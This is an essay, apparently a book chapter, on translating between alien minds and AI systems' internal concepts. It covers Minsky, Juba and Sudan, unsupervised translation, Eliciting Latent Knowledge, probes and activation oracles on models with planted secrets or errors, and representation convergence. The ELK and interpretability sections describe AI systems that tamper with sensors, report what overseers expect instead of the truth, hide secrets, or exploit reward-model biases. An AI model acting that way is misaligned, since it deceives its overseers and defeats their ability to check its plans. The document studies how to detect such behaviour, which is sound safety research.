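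### What aliens might have in common with us

Charity is easier to justify if there is some reason to expect agreement. *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (Minsky, 1985) gives two such reasons. Minsky, a founder of AI research, expected that we could converse with aliens who were willing to cooperate.

His first reason is that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, so it needs ways to represent objects, causes and goals. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion possible subsets of features. He argues that without some way to group features into objects, a mind would never see the same thing twice and couldn't learn from experience.

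His second reason is that some useful ideas have no simple alternatives. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow ran the first few thousand Turing machines, which are minimal computers defined by short lists of rules. Most stopped, erased their input or got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by making a string of symbols longer one symbol at a time. Minsky concludes that any search through simple processes will soon find arithmetic.

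It will also find the same arithmetic, because small changes ruin it. If 139 and 145 were the same number, then 6 would equal 0 and 4 + 5 would equal 3, which is useless for counting sheep. If we left out 4 and said that 2 + 2 = 5, then 5 would have to be even, and after adjusting every other number to match, we would only have renamed the numbers.

Minsky calls his arguments "very weak". The one about arithmetic is fairly convincing, but he only suspects that it extends to objects, causes and goals. He also concedes that these constraints may apply only to the early stages of mental evolution. He says communication with far more advanced aliens might be infeasible, though we could hope to share ways of accounting for space and time. Arithmetic would give two minds somewhere to start, but few human goals can be stated in it.

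The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in *Extraterrestrial Science*, argues that science depends on the bodies, societies and cultures of those who do it. He therefore presumes that we could not understand alien science, just as we could not understand the human science of the remote future. Whiteson and Warner, in *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?*, suggest that technologically advanced aliens may do no science at all. That is possible, since people brewed beer for thousands of years without knowing about yeast.

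Rescher and Minsky could both be right, because aliens might count the way we do but still have an entirely different physics. But Rescher's comparison with future science also suggests how people could come to understand alien science. Newton couldn't have read a modern paper on quantum chemistry, yet students now learn the subject in a few years. People who want to understand a more advanced science may need someone to teach it to them more than they need a translation.

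### Getting help from an unknown partner

In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, the computer scientists Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan (2007) ask whether one mind got what it wanted from communicating with another, rather than whether it understood the other. They published the work in 2008 as *Universal Semantic Communication I*.

They had a good reason to aim for less. Suppose two speakers have dictionaries that are perfect except that "left" is swapped with "right", "clockwise" with "counter-clockwise", and so on. Their conversation might make complete sense to both, and if so, neither could discover the mistake.

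In their model, a "user" with limited computing power wants the answer to a hard yes-or-no question. A "server" could answer it but speaks an unknown language. The server counts as helpful if some efficient user could get correct answers from it, whatever messages it had already received. Juba and Sudan construct a single user that succeeds with every helpful server:

1. The user guesses the answer and picks an interpreter, a program that turns its questions into messages and the server's messages into replies.
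2. Through the interpreter, it asks the server to prove the guess. It asks a series of partly random questions, chosen so that a false claim will almost certainly fail.
3. If the proof succeeds, the user accepts the answer. If it fails, either the guess or the interpreter was wrong, so the user tries another combination.

A bad interpreter wastes time but almost never produces a wrong answer.

The method works for problems in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, however long it takes. An example is whether the first player can force a win in Hex, a game in which players take turns filling the cells of a board. The number of possible games is enormous, but a computer can go through them one at a time and store only the current one.

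No user can succeed with every helpful server on a problem outside PSPACE. Sudan (2009) explains the proof in *Universal Semantic Communication* by imagining a server that misunderstands the user and gives whatever replies end the conversation soonest. A computer with moderate memory could work out those replies and simulate the whole conversation, including the user's final answer. If that answer were always right, the computer could solve the problem by itself, so the problem would be in PSPACE.

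A user that fully understood and trusted the server could get answers to any problem the server could solve. The PSPACE limit for a user that shares no language with the server also applies to one that understands the server but doesn't trust it, because both can rely only on answers they can check.

The method is also extremely slow. The time it takes can double with each extra bit in the shortest interpreter that works, and Juba and Sudan show that this can't be avoided in general. For example, a server might ignore every message that doesn't begin with a certain password. A 40-bit password has about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take about 35 years.

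*Compatibility among Diversity* (Juba, 2013) describes a faster method for servers designed to work well with users like the current one. An AI trained on human text might be such a server, but an alien probably wouldn't be.

Later work covers goals other than computation. *Universal Semantic Communication II* (Juba and Sudan, 2009) proposes that two parties can communicate without a common language if their goals are compatible and they can verify success. Juba gives the example of a user who directs an unfamiliar robot to move goods around a warehouse. The user needs a "sensing function", a rule for deciding from what the user can see whether the goods have arrived. The function must be safe, meaning it almost never reports success wrongly, and viable, meaning the user has some practical way to make it report success. For goals with a definite end, a user can work with every partner in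 a given set if and only if such a function exists.

When people can check the result, they may not need to translate. Juba cites Quine's indeterminacy of translation as a reason to aim for effects in the world instead of recovering the partner's code. But a sensing function isn't safe if the robot can fool the user's camera. Many goals also can't be tested in time. A patient can't observe today whether a medicine will harm her in thirty years, so she has to know what the server's assurances mean.

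### Translating without paired examples

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) study how to translate sperm whale communication, or anything similar, when the translator has only recordings and can't ask questions. Machines can already translate between some human languages, such as English and French, with few or no translated examples, and researchers have tried something similar with the internal representations of AI systems.

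Goldwasser and colleagues define a correct translation as what a mermaid fluent in both languages would say. If English had no words for something, she might say "something about echolocation". Their theory makes three main assumptions:

- The translator has many samples of the source language.
- The correct translator belongs to a known set of candidates, none of which gives two different texts the same translation.
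- A "prior" says how plausible each English text is, and it never rules out a correct translation.

A language model could supply the prior. GPT-3 assigned "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father". The method chooses the candidate translator whose translations are most plausible overall.

A wrong translation can look fine at first. If a candidate translator always turns "reef" into "ocean basin", a whale saying it has just returned from the ocean basin sounds plausible. But if the whale then mentions all the sea turtles there, the translation looks wrong, because turtles don't live at the bottom of the ocean. The more a language can express, the more chances there are to catch such a mistake.

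In the first model, every text states one fact linking two concepts. One example has three Welsh sentences, "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd siarc eog" and "bwytaodd eog bennog". The English sentences include "sharks eat sharks", "sharks eat salmon" and "salmon eat herring". Only "siarc" appears twice in one sentence, so it probably means "shark". "Eog" appears with "siarc" in another sentence, so it is probably "salmon", which leaves "herring" for "bennog".

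With at least 99 per cent probability, the share of mistranslated texts is at most a constant times

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m)

Here n is the number of English concepts, r the number of source concepts, m the number of samples, and d the average number of facts per source concept. The paper's informal summary describes d as a property of the English facts, but the formal theorem uses the source language. The agreement α runs from 0, if the two languages' facts are unrelated, to 1, if they are the same wherever the concepts overlap. More samples reduce only the second term. Doubling d halves the first, so a source language with more facts per concept needs less agreement. In small simulations with up to ten concepts, translation became more accurate as the source language grew.

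The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. For 1,000 source concepts and 10,000 English ones, the constants in the formal theorem put the error bound above 100 per cent, even with perfect agreement and unlimited samples. The model also generates facts at random, whereas real languages may contain more patterns that look alike.

The second model assumes no structure in the source language, only that some texts are nonsense in both languages, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". If a share β of texts is nonsense, the source language has T possible texts, and describing a translator takes B bits, the error is at most a constant times

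B / (β × the smaller of m and T)

Suppose β is 0.1 and the translator takes a million bits to specify, which is tiny for a neural network. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1 per cent would then require about 4 billion samples from a language with at least 67 billion texts. Both bounds also leave out computing time, so finding the best candidate might be impractical.

Plausibility is an imperfect guide to truth. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural, much like the speakers who swapped left and right. A more capable mind's true statements may also look implausible to us. A prior based on texts from 1850 would assign a higher probability to "badly made clocks run slow" than to "moving clocks run slow", so it would count against a translator that correctly reported the theory of relativity.

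### One structure containing every mind

*Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* (2022), by the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram, connects translation with a theory of everything. Wolfram believes all of physics is computation and that everything exists within the "ruliad", the combined result of all possible computations. In his view, different minds occupy different places in the ruliad and may experience different laws of physics. He counts even the weather as an alien intelligence, because he thinks its computations are as sophisticated as a brain's.

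Wolfram argues that translation between almost any two systems is possible in principle, since one sophisticated computation can generally interpret another, but that it gets harder the more the systems differ. Robust concepts can carry over between somewhat different systems. The human idea of excitement, for example, may translate to dogs, but probably not to the weather.

This is speculation, and the essay gives no way to measure the distance between two minds. Being able to run another mind's computation also isn't the same as translating it, since a computer could simulate a storm perfectly without having any concept of a storm. Wolfram accepts something close to this. He says that anyone can pick a simple program and run it, which is like coming face to face with an alien intelligence, but the program's behaviour usually makes no sense to us.

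The ruliad, like Hutter's "run every program", contains every translator, but someone still has to find the right one. If Wolfram is right that there is no "absolute physics", two distant minds couldn't even rely on the laws of physics as a common language.

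## Training a translator on human answers

Designers could train a translator instead of working one out by hand. People would answer questions about situations they understand, and training would adjust the translator until its answers matched theirs. Nobody would have to understand the AI's ontology, but people can't supply answers for the situations where they most need a translator.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned this difficulty into a research problem. The paper came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on making advanced AI safe. Latent knowledge here means facts that a model uses internally but doesn't output.

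### The diamond in the vault

Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but can't work the machinery, so an AI does it in three steps:

1. A predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show.
2. Another model, trained on human judgements, scores how good the predicted video looks.
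3. The AI searches for a sequence with a high score and carries it out.

Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predicted video still looks perfect, so the search may choose one of them.

The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict what the camera would show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answers were honest, the owner could reject a bad plan without knowing how the tampering worked.

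The simplest way to train the reporter is to let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens, and to reward the reporter for matching their answers. The hope is that the reporter will still answer honestly when a stronger AI takes over.

### Why two reporters get the same score

Suppose the predictor and the owner both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with probabilities linking each variable to the ones it depends on. The predictor has a variable for every point in space, whose value is what is there. The owner has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag".

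One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond among the predictor's variables and answers with whichever of the owner's values fits its position. Another, the human simulator, takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, works out what a person would believe after seeing them, and reports that.

Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

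| Situation | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries the diamond off in full view | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it after clumsily taping a photo over the lens | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it and leaves no sign that a person could detect | None | No | Yes |

Training compares a reporter's answers with human labels. People label only the cases they are sure about, so the training data includes only the first three rows, and both reporters get all three right. More data of the same kind won't distinguish the reporters, because every label comes from a person who looked at the video and the actions, and the human simulator copies that process.

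Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. If someone is fooled and labels the fourth case "yes", training penalises the direct translator for answering correctly and rewards the human simulator for repeating the mistake. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because the problem arises even without them.

The difference matters once the AI uses the reporter to choose plans. If the reporter is a human simulator, a plan for undetectable theft counts as a success, so the search is no less likely than before to select it.

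### Why a simplicity penalty can choose the wrong reporter

If the answers can't separate the two reporters, perhaps their internal workings can. Designers could choose the reporter with the lowest value of

errors + λ × length

where length is the number of bits needed to describe the reporter and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At first sight this favours the direct translator. The human simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world and a procedure for reasoning with it, while the translator needs only a rule for each human concept.

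But the human simulator's length depends only on the human model, while the translator's length depends on how far the predictor's ontology is from ours. The figures below are invented and given in millions of bits.

| Predictor's ontology | Direct translator | Human simulator | Shorter reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid objects | 1 | 10 | Translator |
| Molecules | 4 | 10 | Translator |
| Atoms | 8 | 10 | Translator |
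| Quantum fields | 13 | 10 | Simulator |

The penalty works in the first three rows and fails in the last. Training a separate reporter for questions about diamonds would shorten the translator, but the translator could still be longer than the simulator if the predictor's ontology is strange enough.

Christiano and colleagues don't find this example realistic, and point out that the physical world has only finite complexity, so the translator can't keep growing forever. They worry more about messy models that are neither more nor less detailed than ours but are organised in ways we wouldn't recognise. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, the translator should stay fairly short for concepts like "diamond". But a large language model already predicts what people would say, and a human simulator that could reuse this ability might need very few extra bits.

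Penalising computing time is more promising. The predictor has already computed what happens to the diamond, so the direct translator can look up the result, while the human simulator has to reason from the video again. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, even looking up an answer could take a lot of computation, and the human reasoning needed for the training questions might take little. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a clever choice of questions could make the direct translator faster.

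### Proposed strategies and their counterexamples

They test such ideas through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker describes a possible predictor, even an unlikely one, for which that training would produce a bad reporter. They want a method that works in the worst case because they fear that one that works only for present systems could fail with little warning as AI improves.

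In one strategy, a human operator runs the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then labels the result, knowing what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer will answer incorrectly, so training penalizes it.

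The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a much more careful observer, who checks all one hundred flaws. This reporter can match the operator's labels throughout training, but it then fails when the AI uses a transistor effect that no person knows about, because the human model it reasons with lacks that effect.

The builder could use AI assistants to help people do science and so improve the human model. But training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire predictive knowledge than science, so people might never catch up with the network. The builder could instead search for whichever new model lets people make the best predictions, and have them adopt it. But that model might not contain anything that corresponds to a diamond, in which case people would make excellent predictions but still have no translation.

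Another strategy uses the order of the predictor's computation. The predictor simulates the theft before it works out the final video. The direct translator can answer once the theft has been simulated, but the human simulator needs the video. Designers could therefore penalise reporters that rely on later parts of the computation.

The counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera shows a false picture, the owner is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is still uncertain. A bad reporter can answer "yes" as soon as it finds proof that the diamond is safe or that the owner will think so. It therefore answers earlier than the honest reporter, so the penalty favours it.

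The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a later proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. The human simulator still earns the reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video. Its answers then vary with the state but give the owner no new information.

These counterexamples show that the strategies aren't guaranteed to work, but not how often training would produce a human simulator in practice. At the time, Christiano gave about a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution exists, and the group couldn't say whether ontology identification made up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty.

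### Answering only questions that people understand

Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to answer questions that people already understand, in cases where anyone who knew the facts would agree on the answer. They call this narrow elicitation. The reporter doesn't have to teach people new concepts or settle borderline cases.

For example, a predictor might describe the world as constantly changing fields. If its owner asks whether this is the chair she sat on a minute ago, the reporter should say yes, even though the predictor's description includes no lasting object called a chair. If someone has swapped the chair for a copy, the reporter should not say that nothing happened. The reporter needn't decide how many parts of a chair can be replaced before it becomes a different chair.

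They extend this even to mistaken concepts. Suppose people believe that bad air, or miasma, causes flu, and ten guests fall ill after a party. If a virus was responsible, the reporter can say that miasma was present, because the virus causes the pattern of illness that people attribute to miasma. If someone poisoned the guests, it should say that miasma was not to blame. They admit that the boundaries are fuzzier here and wouldn't count a wrong answer about miasma as a clear failure.

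They argue that such answers may be enough for safety because people don't need to settle what they ultimately want before they use a powerful AI. A person could judge what would happen to her over the next day under each plan and choose the future self she would most trust to decide what comes next. That self could choose again, and so on, until someone wise enough could judge the distant future.

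Small errors could build up along this chain, but people already take that risk when they make choices that affect who they will become. The plan also assumes that an AI can keep people safe in the meantime without doing anything whose value is hard to judge. If so, the reporter doesn't need a definition of "person" that covers every possible arrangement of matter. Once it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, and the reporter only has to avoid reporting that all is well.

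### Whether a guarantee would have to contain our values

In 2022, other alignment researchers asked what would follow if someone found a training method with a guarantee. They considered yes-or-no questions and required two things of the reporter:

- It never says "yes" when the true answer is "no", though it may wrongly say "no".
- It says "yes" in at least one case outside the set that people can label.

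Together, the two requirements let designers keep extending the training set, even though the second sounds modest. If the reporter answers "yes" in a new case, the answer is as reliable as a human label, so designers can add the case to the training examples. They can then train a new predictor and reporter on the larger set, use them to add another case, and repeat. If they can always find a predictor that computes something useful for a further case, the process can stop only when it has covered every case.

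That would include cases where the right answer depends on what people care about. Suppose a surgical robot turned a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would look healthy but starve, because its body couldn't use ordinary food. Rotating the dog does no harm, and neither does mirroring a diamond. To extend "healthy" and "diamond" correctly, a method would need to know which changes matter to us, even though its training examples contained only plain facts about dogs and diamonds.

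A method that refused to answer in unfamiliar cases would face the same problem, since it would have to identify which cases were unfamiliar in a way that mattered. The researchers concluded, without a formal proof, that no method could provide both guarantees from a finite set of examples drawn from a narrow range. They didn't rule out that people could find their concepts in a model by studying it piece by piece.

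Readers raised several objections in the comments:

- The argument assumes that the question has a true answer in every case. Narrow elicitation leaves out cases where the meaning is unclear. An AI could choose plans for which the answer is clearly "yes" and never need to know where the boundary lies.
- Steady progress need not cover everything. If the question is whether an essay is about astrology, each round might only add essays with one more blank space at the end.
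- Repeating a procedure can't create information. If the final answers follow from the original examples, a single good inference could have found them. If they don't, no real method could have given the guarantee.
- Some extensions are safe without any knowledge of values, such as the logical consequences of the labelled examples. A method could stop there.

The researchers accepted that they might need a stronger requirement, such as solving a fixed share of the remaining cases each time. They also agreed that repetition can't create information, and said this was why the guarantee seemed impossible.

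A realistic guarantee would also allow some errors. If each round had an independent 99 per cent chance of adding only correct labels, the chance of a hundred rounds without an error would be about 37 per cent. The researchers suggested that several predictors with different sensors could check each other, but one reader pointed out that all of them might make the same mistake.

The first objection is the strongest, because it distinguishes the reporter Christiano and colleagues want from one that can extend any concept to any case. But it doesn't solve the problem of the mirrored dog. Someone who had never heard that molecules can be left-handed or right-handed would think "Is the dog healthy?" had a clear answer, and the reporter would still need some reason not to say "yes".

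### Models with planted errors

Researchers can test parts of this problem on existing language models when they know the truth but the model's output hides it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) finetuned eight small models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". In addition problems, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 14 = 47.

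They then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) as input. A probe trained only on Alice's examples could learn to detect either the correct answer or what the model was about to output. Both fit the training data equally well, as the direct translator and the human simulator do, but they give different results on Bob's examples.

In the hardest test, the probes learned from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and had to judge the hardest quarter of Bob's. The score was the chance that a probe ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes that followed Bob's errors scored 0.53 on average, and probes that read Alice's correct answers scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, and so recovered about three-quarters of the gap:

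(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

When the questions didn't get harder, the best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap. On hard questions, it recovered 92 per cent for whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, but only 40 per cent for school science.

The choice of layer also mattered. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes copied the model's output. Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well as the best layer's probe on the kind of question used in training. This rule needs no labels from Bob's examples, but they proposed it after seeing which layers worked. Someone with a real untrustworthy model couldn't check that the rule still held.

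They also tried to detect when something was wrong without finding the right answer. A detector trained only on Alice's easy questions learned what normal probe readings look like and flagged unusual ones. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of up to 0.95. An owner could use such a warning to reject a plan even if no translation existed.

This is good evidence that a model can represent a correct answer while it outputs a wrong one, and that a probe can find the correct one. It is much weaker evidence about different ontologies, because the models learned about cities and sums from human text and the researchers knew every answer. Mallen and colleagues say they can't run the test in fields where experts struggle, because they would have no known answers to check the probe against.

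### Training models to describe activations

A probe answers one question, but in *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer, in ordinary words, any question about another model's activations. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will be asked about. The researchers insert activations from the original into the copy's processing, alongside a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and train the copy to give the right answer.

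The training examples, about a million in total, were questions about the instructions the original model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activations. All of these have known answers, and anyone who could read the original text could answer most of them.

To test the oracles on information that wasn't in the text, they used models with planted secrets. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, as in the game Taboo. On 20 such models, the oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On models that secretly followed coded instructions, it scored 59 per cent against 52. Methods that relied only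 on conversation with the model did at least as well as the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tasks.

In another test, the researchers finetuned models to give bad advice in one field, such as risky investments, and gave the oracle the difference between the activations before and after finetuning. An automated investigator using the oracle scored about 2 out of 5 on average. A score of 2 means it identified the field but not that the advice was bad.

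An oracle can also do well in training by reconstructing the original text from the activations and then answering as any reader of the text would. This strategy closely resembles the human simulator, and it won't reveal anything the model represents beyond the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that this makes the oracles hard to evaluate. It proposes training on better conversations and using activations from several layers at once, but predicts that the largest gains will come from a better basic training task, which nobody has found yet.

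Karvonen and colleagues checked for such cheating by teaching models invented facts about 100 fictional people, such as a favourite food. They then gave each model only the words "My name is" and one of the names, and asked the oracle about that person. Reconstructing this text would not help the oracle, because the text did not contain the answer. For three openly available models, the oracle answered correctly about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for an untrained copy. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35 per cent.

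The oracles do read something beyond the text, but they miss most of it. The openly available models answered more than 80 per cent correctly when asked the same kind of open question directly. This comparison is a little unfair to the oracles, because the models did hardly better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions, which suggests that they stored the facts in a fragile way. A more practical worry is that an oracle often guesses wrongly and doesn't indicate when it is unsure, since nobody trained it to.

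*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the first one leaves out. The paper's argument relies partly on earlier findings that models explain their own computations better than other models can. Being inside the model may help the second persona access what the model knows, but a persona trained on human answers could still learn to say what people would expect.

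### What a model can put into words

These methods assume that words can express what a model represents. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that only a small part of a model's processing is available to be expressed in words.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the activations for each item in the model's vocabulary, which is usually a word or part of a word. Moving the activations slightly in the direction for "diamond" makes the model more likely to output "diamond", either immediately or later in the text. The researchers average this effect over a thousand varied prompts, to separate what the model is generally ready to say from what happens in one context. The score for each word is then, before a final step turns the scores into probabilities,

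W × norm(J × h)

where h is the activation, J is the average effect of small changes in h on the model's last layer, norm is a standard rescaling, and W converts that layer into scores for words.

Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any time, and most of what the model represents lies outside them. When the researchers suppressed these directions, the model still wrote fluently and made many routine inferences, but it did worse at more complex reasoning. The directions are informative only in some layers. In about the first third of the model they give mostly noise, and in the last few layers they mainly show the next word.

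Gurnee and colleagues compare this with the global workspace theory of the brain, which holds that people can report only what enters a small shared store. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on the work as outsiders in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, but their commentary is not an entirely independent check, because some of the later findings came in response to their questions.

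The result suggests that a model's own reports will leave out most of its processing, even if the model is perfectly honest. Much of what they leave out may be routine, such as keeping track of grammar. A separate translator might still read what the model can't report, as a probe reads activations directly. But the result gives no reason to expect that a model can report everything its owner needs to know.

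The researchers can check the lens by swapping or removing the directions for particular words and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. They can also test it on models deliberately trained to have faults. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit biases in the system that scored it, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. In some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers removed the directions for these words, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had not before. This is stronger evidence than a plausible description because it connects the words to what the model does.

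The lens also picked out a protein's biological function from its raw sequence, which an ordinary reader could not do, though biologists could still check the answer. To show that a method reaches knowledge people lack, researchers would need to use it to find something nobody knew and then confirm the finding independently, as chess players can test an idea from AlphaZero by playing it. The lens could help only if the discovery had a name, because it describes everything in words from the model's vocabulary. A concept that people have never named would appear, at best, as a list of familiar words.

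## What experiments show about the concepts AI systems learn

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Comparing two networks' embeddings directly reveals little, because the networks can use unrelated coordinates, but researchers can compare which inputs each network places close together. If a network trained on photographs and another trained on text place the same things close together, they may have learned some of the same concepts.

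### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claims that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows on a wall. On this view, photographs and sentences are like shadows cast by the same world, and better networks recover more of that world from them.

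Researchers first compared 78 vision models. Those that did well on a standard set of tasks represented images in similar ways, while the weaker ones varied more. The researchers then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that the vision model placed closest to it. They then found the ten captions that the language model placed closest to that image's caption, and counted how many of those captions belonged to the ten images. The score is the average share that matched.

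Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. This means an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 shared neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

They offer three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. For one idealised kind of learner, they also derive what the shared representation would be. This learner is trained to tell things that occur together from things that don't, and the similarity it assigns to a and b is, up to a constant,

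K(a, b) = log(P(a | b) / P(a))

If snow appears in 1 per cent of scenes but in 20 per cent of scenes with a sledge, K is log 20, or about 3. A learner that saw pictures and one that read descriptions would get the same number if each scene had exactly one picture and one description. Real captions leave things out, so the derivation is at best an approximation. Colours are a favourable case. Embeddings learned from which colours occur together in images roughly reproduce how people perceive colours, and so do embeddings learned from which colour words occur together in text.

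Huh and colleagues don't expect every system to converge. A narrow system may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality, and some ideas, such as a belief in free speech, can't be captured in a photograph. They also point out that researchers often try to build systems that think like people, which could produce agreement even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

### What the similarity scores measure

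Some of the reported agreement between networks came from the measures themselves. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examined scores such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs. When a wide network describes each input with many numbers and there are few inputs, such as 8,192 numbers for each of 1,024 inputs, some patterns match by chance. The CKA score of two unrelated networks therefore rises roughly in proportion to the width divided by the number of inputs. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to match by chance because they have more pairs of layers.

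The remedy is to shuffle the captions, so that they no longer belong to their images, and compute the score again many times. If τ is the level that only 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the score is below τ. A raw score of 0.40 with τ at 0.30 becomes about 0.14. When the reported score is the best match across layers, the shuffled scores must be best matches too.

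Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and they found no systematic rise in CKA with scale. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks' representations converge on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart things are.

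That conclusion may still be too generous, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 is a coarse test. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) give the example of a photograph of a car. If the collection contains few other cars, both networks pick those few. In a collection of millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car, so their choices don't match even though both are sensible.

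When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the ten-neighbour score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so size alone doesn't explain the fall. The score between vision and language held steady only if the neighbourhood also grew, to 1 per cent of the collection. They also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer follow the rising trend when ranked by reasoning and knowledge tests. The trend partly continues on two measures closer to predicting text.

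Their own results show a less clear divide between shared coarse concepts and unshared fine ones. On a set of labelled photographs with long captions, they correlated the distances that two models assign to pairs of items. For distances between whole categories, the correlation between vision and language models was 0.79, about 84 per cent of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Within a category, it was 77 to 85 per cent as high as for vision models. On this measure, relative to the agreement between vision models, vision and language models agree about the differences between dogs nearly as well as about the difference between dogs and boats.

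Translation may also be possible when the two networks' neighbours differ. Both networks might represent the car's pose and its model but weight them differently, and a translator could then recover either one. Huh and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single linear map from a vision model to a language model was enough to produce useful captions.

Similarity can also exist before a network has learned anything, so a high similarity score doesn't by itself show that networks have learned the same concepts. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA similarity score of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, and attributes the similarity after training to similar architectures and similar text. But training could have removed one kind of similarity and created another, so these two scores don't show where the similarity between trained models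 comes from. The paper also finds that agreement is strongest in the layers that process the input, and on hard problems where the models' reasoning fails.

The critics and defenders now disagree more about what the resemblance between networks means than about whether it exists. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a match between two embeddings isn't enough to show that they are about the same thing, and researchers need to study how each system uses them. None of these similarity scores tests whether networks meet the conditions under which the natural latent theorem guarantees a translation.

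### Translating embeddings without paired examples

Building a translator is a more demanding test than computing a score. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a translator, vec2vec, for models that turn a passage of text into a single embedding, the kind search engines use to find related documents. Vec2vec is given embeddings from two models but never both models' embeddings of the same passage, so it has no dictionary, much like the translator of whale recordings that Goldwasser and colleagues imagined.

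The translator converts an embedding into a shared format, then converts that into the other model's format. Training imposes four requirements:

- A second network, trained to detect translated embeddings, should be unable to tell them from real ones.
- Converting an embedding to the shared format and back should leave it nearly unchanged.
- So should translating it into the other model's format and back.
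- Two passages that were similar before translation should be equally similar afterwards.

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million passages per model, drawn from Wikipedia and questions people had asked. They tested it on groups of 8,192 new passages, counting a translation as correct if it was closer to the right passage's embedding than to any other. Between models built on different base networks, the translations were correct 82 to 100 per cent of the time. Results for models built on the same base network are weak evidence, because their embeddings matched correctly at least 99 per cent of the time without translation.

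| Test, for models with different base networks | Correct matches |
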